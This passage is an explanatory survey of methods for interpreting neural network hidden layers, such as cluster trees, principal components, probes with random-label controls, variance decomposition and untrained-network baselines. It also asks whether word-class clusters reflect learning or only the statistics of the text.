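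Elman's choice gave the worst result. It separated nouns from verbs poorly and mixed up some of the smaller classes. When Chater and Conkey averaged the states just before each word, the tree separated nouns from verbs and the kinds of noun very well, and the kinds of verb a little less precisely. The changes in state worked about as well. Their network also predicted less accurately than Elman's, with an error of about 0.2 against 0.05, which may be why the standard method failed for them. (They suspected their way of coding the words, with one input unit each, but Elman's published account describes the same coding.)

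They concluded that no single clustering is the right one, because each corresponds to a different statistic of the text. Averaging the states after a word groups words by what tends to follow them, while averaging the states before it groups words by what tends to precede them. They also built a tree from next-word probabilities without a network. It closely resembled the poor tree from their network, so they attributed the poor groups to the data. But Elman got a clean tree from the same grammar, which suggests that the network matters too.

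### A comparison on a network that reads aloud

Clustering is one of several ways to look for structure in a hidden layer. The methods differ in whether they use categories specified beforehand, and this affects which results are surprising.

| Method | What it produces | Given the categories? | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | Nested groups | No | Trees from data without groups |
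| Principal components | Directions in which the points vary most | No | How much variation they cover, and whether the output depends on them |
| Multidimensional scaling | A map that keeps the order of the distances | No | How well distances on the map match the originals |
| Discriminant analysis | A direction that best separates given groups | Yes | Randomly chosen groups, and new data |
| Probe | A classifier that reads a label off the vector | Yes | Random labels, and new words |

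Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, applied the first four methods to a descendant of NETtalk that learned to pronounce one-syllable English words. The network had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task required, and correctly pronounced all 2,998 training words and 98.8% of a set of invented ones. If a method puts a word in the wrong group here, the error comes from the method, because the network pronounces the word correctly.

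Bullinaria averaged the hidden vectors for each of the 65 main pairings of a letter with a sound, then clustered the averages into a tree. Vowels grouped with vowels, consonants with consonants and silent letters with silent letters, with a few exceptions, such as a pronounced "k" among the silent letters.

The tree of individual words was less reliable. Bullinaria clustered 72 words containing "i", and the main division appeared to be between long vowels, as in "pine", and short ones, as in "pin". But "give" was next to "gibe", which has a long vowel, and "pint" was with "tint". "Find" and "mind" were also on the short side. The words were grouped by the spelling rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel, even though the network had learned the exceptions. A word's cluster can therefore differ from how the network treats it.

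This is partly because most of the "i" words were about equally far apart, so the tree depended on small differences. The distances between them averaged 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Bullinaria notes that points in a space with many dimensions tend to spread out evenly. But when he trained a network with only 30 hidden units, the exceptions still fell into the wrong clusters.

The first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they misplaced many of the same exceptions. The first three together covered only about 24% of the variation, so a plot of two or three left most of it out. More generally, a feature's share of the variation may not reflect how much the task depends on it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and the other hard. The task needed both equally,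 and the network used both in the same way in its final step. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%. Principal components would therefore put the easy feature first.

Multidimensional scaling moves points around on a flat map until the order of the distances between them matches the original order as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, the rank correlation between the map distances and the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. On the map of individual words, exceptions were still in the wrong place, but they tended to lie at the edges of clusters, close to the regular words with similar spellings. The match worsened as the number of words grew.

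Discriminant analysis starts from the categories and looks for a direction that separates them. Bullinaria measured its success as the variation between the groups divided by the total variation, so 1 means perfect separation. With 160 words, the score was 1.0000 for long and short "i", and also 1.0000 when he assigned the words to two groups at random. When there are fewer points than dimensions, some direction almost always separates any two groups.

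With all 511 available cases, the true groups scored 0.98 and the random ones 0.61. Despite this difference, the direction failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly. Bullinaria then generated 14,766 words and non-words, found that the groups overlapped, and adjusted the direction step by step until it classified every case correctly. The same adjustment also separated randomly assigned groups, but not in the network with 30 hidden units, which suggests that unnecessary units had let the method find meaningless separations.

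The network's own output weights gave the most accurate picture. Each sound has one output unit, and the weights leading to it define a direction in the hidden space, so these weights already give the direction that distinguishes long from short "i". The direction found by discriminant analysis was 113° away from it, and even the adjusted one was 63° away. In the smaller network, the angles were 24° and 3°. Measured along the output weights, every word was on the correct side of the boundary, and the words nearest to it, such as "pint", "hive" and "wind", had conflicting patterns. This approach is simple only when the hidden layer feeds directly into the output and each output unit has a clear meaning.

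### Probes and random labels

A probe is also given the categories, and it can mislead for the same reason as discriminant analysis. A flexible enough probe can learn to assign almost any labels to the vectors, especially if it can recognise individual words and memorise a label for each.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

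| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorising. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read.

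*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but its random tag never changes, so the best possible probe for the control task is a lookup table. The objection is weaker for animacy, because "dog" nearly always keeps the same label in the real task too. But a lookup table would then also do well at animacy, so a probe for animacy should be tested on nouns that were absent from its training, where memorised labels don't help.

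Controls of this kind are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, presents selectivity as the way to judge whether a probe's accuracy reflects the vectors. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is absent. If the probe is linear, its failure shows only that no linear rule could read the property at that point in the network.

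### Separating a word from its class

Clustering gives each vector one place, although a vector may reflect both which word it is and what kind of word it is. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a hidden vector belongs to each. They used words that occur in two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and averaged the hidden vectors for each word in each class. They then split each average into parts:

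M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

M[i, c] is the average vector for word i in class c, and μ is the average of all these vectors. The item part, α(i), is the word's average over both classes minus μ. The class part, β(c), is the average over all words in that class minus μ. The item-by-class part, γ(i, c), is what remains of M[i, c] after subtracting μ, α(i) and β(c), and is specific to that word in that class.

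Suppose a single hidden unit averages 0.2 for "walk" as a noun, 0.4 for "walk" as a verb, and 0.8 for "play" as either. The overall average is 0.55. "Walk" averages 0.25 below that, and verbs average 0.05 above it. Adding these gives 0.35 for "walk" as a verb, but the actual value is 0.4, so the item-by-class part is 0.05. The size of each part is the sum of its squared values across all four cases, divided by the total for the three parts. Here the item part is about 93% of the total, and the class and item-by-class parts are about 4% each.

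Sampling noise would distort these sizes. Each average comes from a limited number of sentences, and since γ is whatever remains, it would absorb the errors and seem larger than it is. Houghton and colleagues therefore divide the occurrences into two halves and calculate every part separately in each. They do not square one estimate. They multiply the two estimates together, unit by unit, and add the products:

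size of γ ≈ γ₁ · γ₂

If γ₁ and γ₂ are each the true part plus an independent error, the errors cancel on average in the inner product of γ₁ and γ₂, leaving the true squared length. Squaring a single estimate would also square its error, which could then never cancel. The split is repeated 200 times, and a part counts as present if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero.

They tested the measure on artificial vectors whose parts they had set. With at least 768 dimensions and 24 occurrences of each word in each class, the method estimated a true share of 0.100 as 0.1007. It also falsely detected an item-by-class part about 5% of the time when there was none, as expected with a 95% interval. Raising the variation between contexts to 50 times the variation between words and classes barely changed the results.

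The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts. The word, the class, their combination and the context each affected the probability of the next word, and the researchers controlled the strength of each effect. Across 37,800 training runs, a stronger effect in the language generally produced a larger corresponding part in the hidden layer. But networks whose units set negative sums to zero, a common design, often formed an item-by-class part even when the language had none. In the widest networks, the median share of this part was only 0.0056, but the method detected it in 45% of runs. Purely linear networks cannot form such a part when the language has none. A small item-by-class part in a trained network may therefore come from the network's design rather than from how people use the word.

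Houghton and colleagues then applied the method to six transformers. Three were trained on about 100 million words of the kind of language children encounter (BabyLM), and three on a general collection of about 300 billion word pieces (Pythia). They used 78 words that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and they rescaled each dimension because of the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel had found. The table gives the results for the last hidden layer. Its final column compares the class part with all the variation between single occurrences, including variation from the surrounding sentence.

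| Model | Item | Class (noun or verb) | Item-by-class | Class part as a share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 2.5% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8% | 7.7% | 23.5% | 2.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6% | 9.5% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | 2.4% |

The difference between nouns and verbs accounted for 1.5% to 3.1% of the variation in the vector. For 49 nouns that occurred as both subjects and objects, the difference between subjects and objects accounted for 1.1% to 2.6%. (The paper's main text swaps these two ranges, but the tables in its appendices agree with each other.) Context accounted for 56% to 72% of the variation.

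If we clustered single occurrences by distance, "walk" as a noun would probably be nearer to "walk" as a verb than to most other nouns. But the class part of a vector can be small and still be easy to read and important to the output. After the model's output weights were applied to the same vectors, the class part grew to between 12% and 15% of the three parts combined. As in Bullinaria's network, distances in the hidden layer understated information that the output weights amplify.

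Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to tell a single word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was right 90% of the time in the largest BabyLM model and 94% in the largest Pythia model, compared with about 50% after they shuffled the labels within each word. The models therefore distinguish "walk" the noun from "walk" the verb partly in a way specific to "walk".

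The method cannot do the same for animacy with ordinary nouns, because it needs words that occur in both classes. "Dog" is nearly always animate and "rock" nearly always inanimate, so the method would count any information about their animacy in the item part, along with everything else about the word. Separating animacy from the rest would require nouns that are animate in some contexts and inanimate in others, such as "peanut", which becomes animate in a story about a peanut that falls in love.

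## Groups that appear before any training

An untrained network has random weights, but its activation vectors still depend on which words come in and in what order. That dependence can be enough to produce clusters, for example through averaging or through the way a recurrent network mixes each new input with a copy of its previous state.

### Averages over shared contexts

In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that words of the same class will have similar average hidden vectors even in a network that has learned nothing. This happens because a hidden vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same words.

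Take a small language in which the nouns "dog" and "cup" follow "the" or "a" equally often, and the verbs "eat" and "go" follow "they" or "we" equally often. The network has two hidden units and random weights. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the squashing function and ignore everything before the previous word. A hidden vector is then the sum of two contributions, one from the current word and one from the previous word. Random weights might give these values:

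| Current word | Contribution | Previous word | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.1, 0.0) | the | (0.9, 0.4) |
| cup | (−0.1, 0.1) | a | (−0.5, 0.6) |
| eat | (0.0, −0.1) | they | (0.7, −0.1) |
| go | (0.1, 0.1) | we | (−0.7, −0.1) |

"Dog" is at (1.0, 0.4) after "the" and at (−0.4, 0.6) after "a", so its average is (0.3, 0.5). The averages for the other words are (0.1, 0.6) for "cup", (0.0, −0.2) for "eat" and (0.1, 0.0) for "go". The two nouns are 0.22 apart, as are the two verbs, and the closest noun and verb are 0.54 apart. A tree built from these averages separates nouns from verbs perfectly, because averaging added the same midpoint, (0.2, 0.5), to both nouns and a different one, (0.0, −0.1), to both verbs.

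The distances between single occurrences are quite different from those between averages. "Dog" after "the" is 1.41 away from "dog" after "a", but 0.45 away from "go" after "they". The check in Elman's footnote detects this by clustering single occurrences instead of averages. Occurrences of a word should always be closer to one another than to occurrences of other words. The example fails this check, but Elman's trained network passed it because no occurrence fell into another word's branch.

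In this example the previous word has more influence than the current one, which may not be true of a real network. But with 150 hidden units, random lists of input weights are all about equally far apart, so even a modest shift shared by a whole class may determine which averages join first.

The check is also less informative about the upper branches of a tree, where whole classes join. Ward's linkage, for instance, joins groups based only on their sizes and the distance between their averages. A tree of single occurrences could therefore group them by word at the bottom and by average further up, which would reintroduce the artefact.

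The split between animate and inanimate nouns is especially vulnerable to this problem. In Elman's templates, most animate nouns come first in a sentence, right after the last word of an unrelated sentence, while nearly all inanimate nouns come right after a verb. An untrained network could produce different averages for the two groups because of this difference alone. Elman didn't publish a tree from the network before training, so his paper doesn't show how much of the animate branch was already there.

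### A network that shrinks distances

An untrained network may even pass Plate's check. In the late 1980s, David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland trained a simple recurrent network on strings from the Reber grammar, which psychologists had used to study unconscious learning. The grammar is a diagram of numbered states joined by lettered arrows, and a valid string spells out a route from start to end. They published a cluster tree of the untrained network's hidden vectors, which were already grouped by the most recent letter. They still credited training with the clusters they found later.

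Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, disputed this explanation with a network that never learned anything. It had two hidden units, and he drew its weights from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it receives the letter T, its new activations are:

h₁(t) = σ(−0.445 h₁(t − 1) − 0.433 h₂(t − 1) − 0.720)

h₂(t) = σ(0.759 h₁(t − 1) + 0.493 h₂(t − 1) + 1.233)

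Here σ is the logistic function. For the other letters, only the last number in each line changes.

Now imagine two copies of this network in opposite corners of the state space, one with both units at 0 and the other with both at 1. They are 1.41 apart, the largest distance possible. Both receive T, and the distance between them changes as follows:

1. T adds the same numbers to both copies, so its contribution cancels out of the difference between them.
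2. The four context weights act on the difference. These particular weights can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.09 at most.
3. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so it cuts the difference to a quarter or less.

Each step therefore leaves at most 1.09 × 0.25, or about 0.27, of the previous distance. Here the copies land at (0.33, 0.77) and (0.17, 0.92), which are 0.22 apart. If both then receive X, they end up 0.012 apart, so the starting point makes almost no difference after two shared letters.

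From the middle of the state space, the letter X sends the network to (0.31, 0.41) and V sends it to (0.66, 0.90). Each letter maps the whole square onto its own small patch, which contains smaller patches for the preceding letter. Mathematicians call a set of shrinking maps like this an iterated function system, and such systems also generate fractals. If the patches do not overlap much, a clustering procedure will find them and produce a tree sorted by the last letter, then by the one before it, and so on.

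Kolen ran all valid Reber strings of up to eight letters through the network, and the tree grouped them by their last two letters. In this grammar, the last two letters determine the current state. For example, TX and SX lead to one state and XX to another. Each cluster therefore corresponded to a single state of the grammar, and someone who saw only the tree could easily have concluded that the network had learned the grammar.

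According to Kolen, training mostly adjusts how the output layer uses these existing clusters. He called the most cited discovery attributed to training "a property independent of its training". He got similar nested groups from a second design that gave each letter its own context weights.

Kolen's conclusion goes further than his demonstration supports. The Reber grammar is an unusually favourable case because two letters are enough to determine the state. Kolen also acknowledged that networks usually start with small weights, which make the patches overlap, and that much of the learning time goes into separating them. Separating them changes the hidden layer as well as how the output layer uses it.

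Contraction also groups only histories that end in the same way. It gives no reason for "dog" to land near "cat", because their random input weights push the state in unrelated directions. In Elman's tree, contraction could explain why all the occurrences of "boy" stayed together, and why those at the end of a sentence grouped further by the words before them, but it could not by itself explain the noun branch. Contraction fails when the context weights are large enough to stretch distances more than the squashing function shrinks them.

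### Predictors built from untrained networks

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, agreed with Kolen about where the clusters come from but not that they are uninformative. They gave the contraction argument in a general form. If two sequences end in the same n symbols, the distance between the resulting hidden states satisfies:

distance ≤ Cⁿ √N

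C is the largest fraction of the distance between two states that can remain after one step, and N is the number of hidden units. With Kolen's weights, C is 0.27 and N is 2, so any two states that follow the same three letters are within about 0.03 of each other. A cluster in an untrained network therefore corresponds to a recent stretch of input. Recent input is often useful for prediction, and Markov models predict the next symbol from the last few symbols alone. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater called this tendency to organise states before training "architectural bias".

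To test how useful the clusters are, Tiňo and his co-authors turned them into predictors. They ran a training sequence through a network with fixed random weights and saved the hidden vectors. They then divided the vectors into as many as 300 groups with k-means, a procedure that assigns each point to the nearest of a preset number of centres, and counted how often each symbol came next after a vector in each group. To predict a new sequence, they run it through the same network and look up the counts for the group that the current hidden vector falls into.

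The experiments used two kinds of data. One was a record of 10,000 changes in the activity of a chaotic laser, sorted into four symbols, with the last 2,000 kept for testing. The other was an artificial language of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order. Predicting the second half of a long string requires memory of the whole first half, not just the last few symbols.

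The table gives the average error over ten runs of networks with 16 hidden units. A score of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 is the score for treating all four symbols as equally likely. The Markov model in the first row uses a longer memory for some histories than for others, and the table shows its best scores.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
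| Clusters from the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Outputs of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the untrained clusters beat the Markov model, and training the network improved the score by only 0.03. On the nested strings, even a perfect predictor would score about 0.48, because some symbols are unpredictable. The untrained clusters scored 0.20 above that limit and the trained network 0.04 above it, so training removed about four fifths of the avoidable error. How much training contributes to a network's success thus depends on whether the task needs more than recent history. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained recurrent network with predictors of this kind.

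These predictors do learn, since their counts come from the training sequence, but the learning takes place outside the hidden layer. The Markov model extends its memory only where another symbol would change the prediction, while the untrained network separates histories whether or not the difference affects what comes next.

Some engineers use this effect deliberately. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén connect it to echo state machines in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*. These machines keep a large random recurrent layer fixed and train only the output weights, so their output can depend on clusters that training did not produce.

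### Clusters that match the states of an automaton

When a task depends on more than the most recent inputs, contraction brings together states that the network has to keep apart. Suppose a network must track whether a string has contained an even number of 1s. The strings 0100 and 1100 end in the same three symbols, but the first has an odd number of 1s and the second an even one. Strong contraction would put the states these strings produce so close together that the output layer could barely distinguish them.

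Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, examined whether trained networks form clusters that match the states a task requires. They used 59 formal languages, most of them randomly generated. Each had a known automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol, much like the Reber diagram. They trained two versions of Elman's design, LSTMs, and GRUs, a related design, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. They then clustered each network's hidden vectors and compared the clusters with the automaton's states.

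A cluster's ambiguity is 0 if all its vectors correspond to the same automaton state and 1 if it mixes all the states equally. K-means reached zero ambiguity for 58% of the networks, but only when it could make eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. With that many clusters, the average ambiguity was 0.018 and the worst was 0.67. A linear classifier trained on the correct state labels separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. So the states were usually linearly separable, but often did not form one compact cluster each.

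One of their clustering methods did even better, producing perfect clusters for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks. However, the researchers point out that it sometimes made about 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors, and clusters that small are trivially unambiguous.

The best evidence about training comes from tracking networks as they learn. In the plotted runs, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for Elman's design, −0.96 for the LSTM and −0.90 for the GRU. Contraction alone would not produce this trend. Random weights can produce clusters, but these came to match the automaton's states as the networks got better at the task.

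The starting weights still affected the trained networks. In another experiment, the researchers built networks by hand to encode an automaton, added noise to the weights and trained them again. After training, these networks had smaller distances between states, and two of the clustering methods found fewer clusters in them. But this set included only networks with perfect accuracy, so the number of clusters may reflect accuracy as well as the starting weights.

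Earlier researchers worried that such clusters might not last. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, found that the clusters became unstable as test strings grew longer. Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, warned that extracting an automaton from a network's states can give an illusory description, because coarse measurements hide small differences in the starting state that can grow. Muškardin and colleagues found that ambiguity stayed constant on sequences of 100 to 200 symbols, as long as the network stayed accurate on them.

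### Transformers with random weights

Transformers do not copy a hidden state from one word to the next as Elman's network does, so the contraction argument does not apply to them directly. But recent studies have applied the same comparison to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for examining language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A language model then describes when each feature is active, and an automated test measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity.

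Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' features were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance in a control where a trained model received a new random code for a word piece each time it appeared. Any consistent link between a word and its code seems to raise the score, and random weights preserve that link.

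Heap and his co-authors did find a difference in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different word pieces. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, so later features responded to more varied text. In the random models it stayed low, and most features responded to only one or a few word pieces. This resembles Kolen's result, where an untrained network's activity reflected which input arrived but did not group different inputs by what they had in common.

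Training made a clearer difference in other comparisons. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because its concepts are often tied to rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

Another kind of baseline randomises the autoencoder rather than the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but kept part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of whether editing features changes the model's behaviour in a targeted way, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

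The same study used artificial data with 3,200 known features. In one setting, a common type of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only three of the features, while another type recovered almost all of them. A tool can therefore score well on the usual measures without finding the structure that produced the data. This baseline tests the tool and gives little evidence about what the language model learned.

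### The limits of an untrained baseline

If a cluster appears at full strength before training, its presence afterwards is not evidence that the network learned it, though the trained network may still use it, as an echo state machine does. A cluster that appears only after training cannot come from the network's design and input codes alone, but it might reflect only the word statistics of the training text.

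The comparison also depends on which random network is the baseline. Heap and colleagues used both the Pythia models' actual starting weights and new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The networks with new random weights resembled the trained models more closely. In a recurrent network, the scale of the weights determines whether distances shrink, so a baseline with small starting weights could lack clusters that a network with larger random weights would have. Several random networks of each kind are better than one. The groups themselves also need comparing, since similar overall scores did not show the difference between features for single word pieces and broader features.

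The experiment would take little compute on Elman's network. Researchers could run the same sentences through it before and after training and build a cluster tree each time. In his templates, verbs that never take an object, such as "think", and verbs of perception both come only after human nouns, but only the perception verbs take an object. Preceding words therefore cannot separate the two kinds of verb. If they formed separate groups only after training, over many random starts, that would mean the network had learned something about what comes next. The animate branch is harder to judge because preceding words already favour it, so researchers would have to measure how much training widened the gap between animate and inanimate nouns.

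## How word statistics and learning produce the groups

*Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories* (Finch and Chater, 1992) obtained groups like Elman's without any network, by counting which words occur near which others in ordinary English text. If counting finds the same categories, the tree from a network's hidden layer may be evidence more about the text than about the network.

### Counting neighbours

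Linguists often test whether two words belong to the same class by swapping one for the other and asking whether the sentence is still grammatical. That test needs someone who already speaks the language. Finch and Chater's version needs only a large body of text, and it puts two words together if they have occurred in similar surroundings. It has four steps:

1. Take the 1,000 most common words in the text as targets, and the 150 most common as context words.
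2. At every occurrence of a target, record which context words stand two places before it, one place before, one place after and two places after.
3. Add up the records. Each target now has four lists of 150 counts, which join into one list of 600 numbers.
4. Measure how similar the lists are for every pair of targets, and build a tree by hierarchical clustering.

Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, illustrate the second step with the sentence "the cow jumped over the moon". If the target is "jumped", the counts go up by one for "the" two places before it, "cow" one place before, "over" one place after and "the" two places after.

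Here is a smaller table with invented counts, using only the places right next to the target.

| Target | "the" before | "to" before | "you" before | "is" after | "the" after | "it" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 40 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| cup | 18 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| push | 1 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| take | 2 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 44 | 25 |

Finch and Chater compared the lists by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the counts and not on their size. To calculate it, rank the counts in each row, take the difference d between the two words' ranks in each column, and put the squared differences into this formula, where n is the number of columns:

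ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For "dog" and "cup" the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. The counts for "push" and "take" are in the same order, so ρ is 1. Every pairing of a noun with a verb gives a negative value, so the tree has the nouns on one branch and the verbs on the other.

Straight-line distance would wrongly place "push" closer to "cup" (26 apart) than to another verb, "take" (62 apart), because "take" is nearly four times as common as "push". Finch and Chater favoured rank correlation partly because they wanted a measure that ignores how common a word is. But they also favoured it because its trees agreed with standard linguistics, so their choice of method relied partly on knowing the right answer.

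### Newsgroup posts and speech to children

Finch and Chater used 40 million words of posts to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The main branches of the tree corresponded to word classes such as nouns, adjectives, prepositions and several verb forms. They set aside words with no clear class, such as "edu" and single letters, and found fewer than 5% of the rest on the wrong branch. That figure slightly understates the error rate, because they named each branch after the majority of the words on it. Many smaller branches contained words with a common subject, such as computing, countries or numbers.

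They also replaced each word with its class label and ran the method again on short sequences of labels. A determiner plus a noun landed near a determiner plus an adjective plus a noun, so the method had found something like the noun phrase. Words that are about equally common as nouns and as verbs had formed their own class, which behaved like the nouns after a determiner and like the verbs before an object pronoun.

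Redington and his co-authors applied the method to the adult speech in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with and around children. The speech came to 2.5 million words from over 3,000 speakers and was full of false starts and made-up words. They cut the tree into 37 groups, and the 12 largest held 910 of the 1,000 target words. The largest group had 317 words, which they labelled as nouns.

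The scores compare the groups with each word's most common class in a lexical database. Accuracy is the fraction of word pairs grouped together by the method that belong to the same class. Completeness is the fraction of same-class pairs that the method grouped together. The random scores come from assigning words at random to groups of the same sizes.

| Context counted | Accuracy | Random | Completeness | Random |
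|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next word | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| The two words before | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The words before a target were a better guide to its class than the word after it. This fits Chater and Conkey's finding that a network's states just before a word produced a better cluster tree than its states just after. Redington and colleagues chose by hand where to cut their tree into groups, and they treated their best scores as an upper limit on what could be learned from the counts.

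Steven Pinker argued in 1984 that coincidences would mislead a child who learned from such patterns. A child who had heard "John eats meat", "John eats slowly" and "the meat is good" might conclude that "the slowly is good" is correct English. Redington and his co-authors reply that this objection applies to drawing conclusions from single examples. "Meat" and "slowly" share one context here, but over millions of words they appear in very different contexts.

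The method does need a lot of text. An earlier study of the same collection, *Distributional Information and the Acquisition of Linguistic Categories* (Redington, Chater and Finch, 1993), also clustered the children's own speech, using about half a million words for each year of age from two upwards. Noun and verb groups appeared but were much less clear than those from the adults' speech.

None of these scores measures whether the groups reflect animacy. Finch and Chater also used a clustering network to sort 2,000 words into 100 groups by the same kind of counts from Usenet. One group contained "dog" and "animal" along with "disks", "menu" and "tape". Another contained "women", "parents" and "children" along with "fonts", "tools" and "computers". In the published groups, the counts had largely separated singular nouns from plural ones, but not living things from other things.

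A finer clustering might have separated animate from inanimate nouns. But the most common English words, such as "the", "of" and "is", are strong clues to whether a neighbouring word is a noun and very weak clues to whether it refers to something alive. Elman's artificial sentences had no such words, so the main clue to a noun's class was which verbs it appeared with. Finch and Chater's results are therefore better evidence that counting can replace the network for separating nouns from verbs than for separating animate from inanimate nouns.

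### Evidence about the text or about the network

Before this work, some researchers had hoped that cluster trees would connect a low-level description of a network, in weights and activations, with a high-level one, in categories and rules. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was the closest thing a network had to a traditional theory of what a system knows. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argued that Finch and Chater had undermined this hope. Elman's hidden vectors form linguistic categories, and counts of short word sequences form much the same ones. Thornton concluded that the network is only sampling those counts. Cluster analyses like Elman's would then provide information primarily about "the environment in which the networks were trained", and any other device that sampled the same counts would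 do as well.

Thornton wrongly describes Elman's network as learning from raw English sentences. Its sentences were generated by a program with a 29-word vocabulary, while Finch and Chater's tree came from Usenet text. Because the trees came from different texts, their similarity does not show that the network was collecting Finch and Chater's counts. Chater and Conkey's comparison is fairer because it uses Elman's own grammar. It partly supports Thornton, although Elman's network produced a cleaner tree than their counts did.

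The larger difficulty is that a network need not encode every regularity in its training text. A text contains an enormous number of them, including how often each word occurs and which words tend to be five places apart, and a network trained on one task may pick up some and miss others. Redington and his co-authors note that a significant proportion of attempts to train Elman's kind of network may fail altogether. Finding the noun cluster in a particular network therefore tells us something about that network that we could not have learned from the text alone.

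Different learners can also form different groups from the same text. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* compares three networks trained on about five million words of speech to children. Elman's design handled this real language, which Finch, Chater and Redington had all doubted it could do. On conversations not used in training, its uncertainty about the next word fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 4,100 equally likely words to choosing among 44. Its hidden vectors for 720 nouns, from categories such as mammals, vehicles and furniture, showed both categories and a hierarchy. An LSTM formed very similar groups.

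The third network, Skip-gram, predicts the words around a given word without information about their order. It relied more on thematic relations, which link things that occur in the same situations (such as a dog and a lead), than on taxonomic relations, which link things of the same kind. Thornton could reply that Skip-gram simply samples a different statistic, and that is probably right. But then the clusters show something about the network, namely which of the text's many statistics it has learned.

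The argument still shows that if counting produces a category, finding that category in a hidden layer is no evidence that the network does anything more sophisticated than counting. The category may nevertheless be real, and Thornton did not claim otherwise. He contrasted natural classes, whose boundaries show up in the world, with arbitrary ones, such as all the blue things that have been within six feet of someone singing "Amazing Grace". He saw no reason in principle why statistical regularities should not underlie every natural class, and by the end of the paper he thought they almost certainly do. On that view, a cluster might reflect a natural category because it reflects statistics, though this doesn't settle whether it represents the category.

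### Why training separates broad classes first

Counting collects all the regularities in one pass through the text, whereas a network learns them gradually and often in a particular order. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) investigated this with a simple network that David Rumelhart had designed. The network learns facts about things, such as that a canary can fly, rather than sequences of words. During training, its hidden vectors first separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another. McClelland had noticed that children's concepts seem to develop similarly, and he and Rogers also used the model to study dementia, in which people gradually lose such distinctions.

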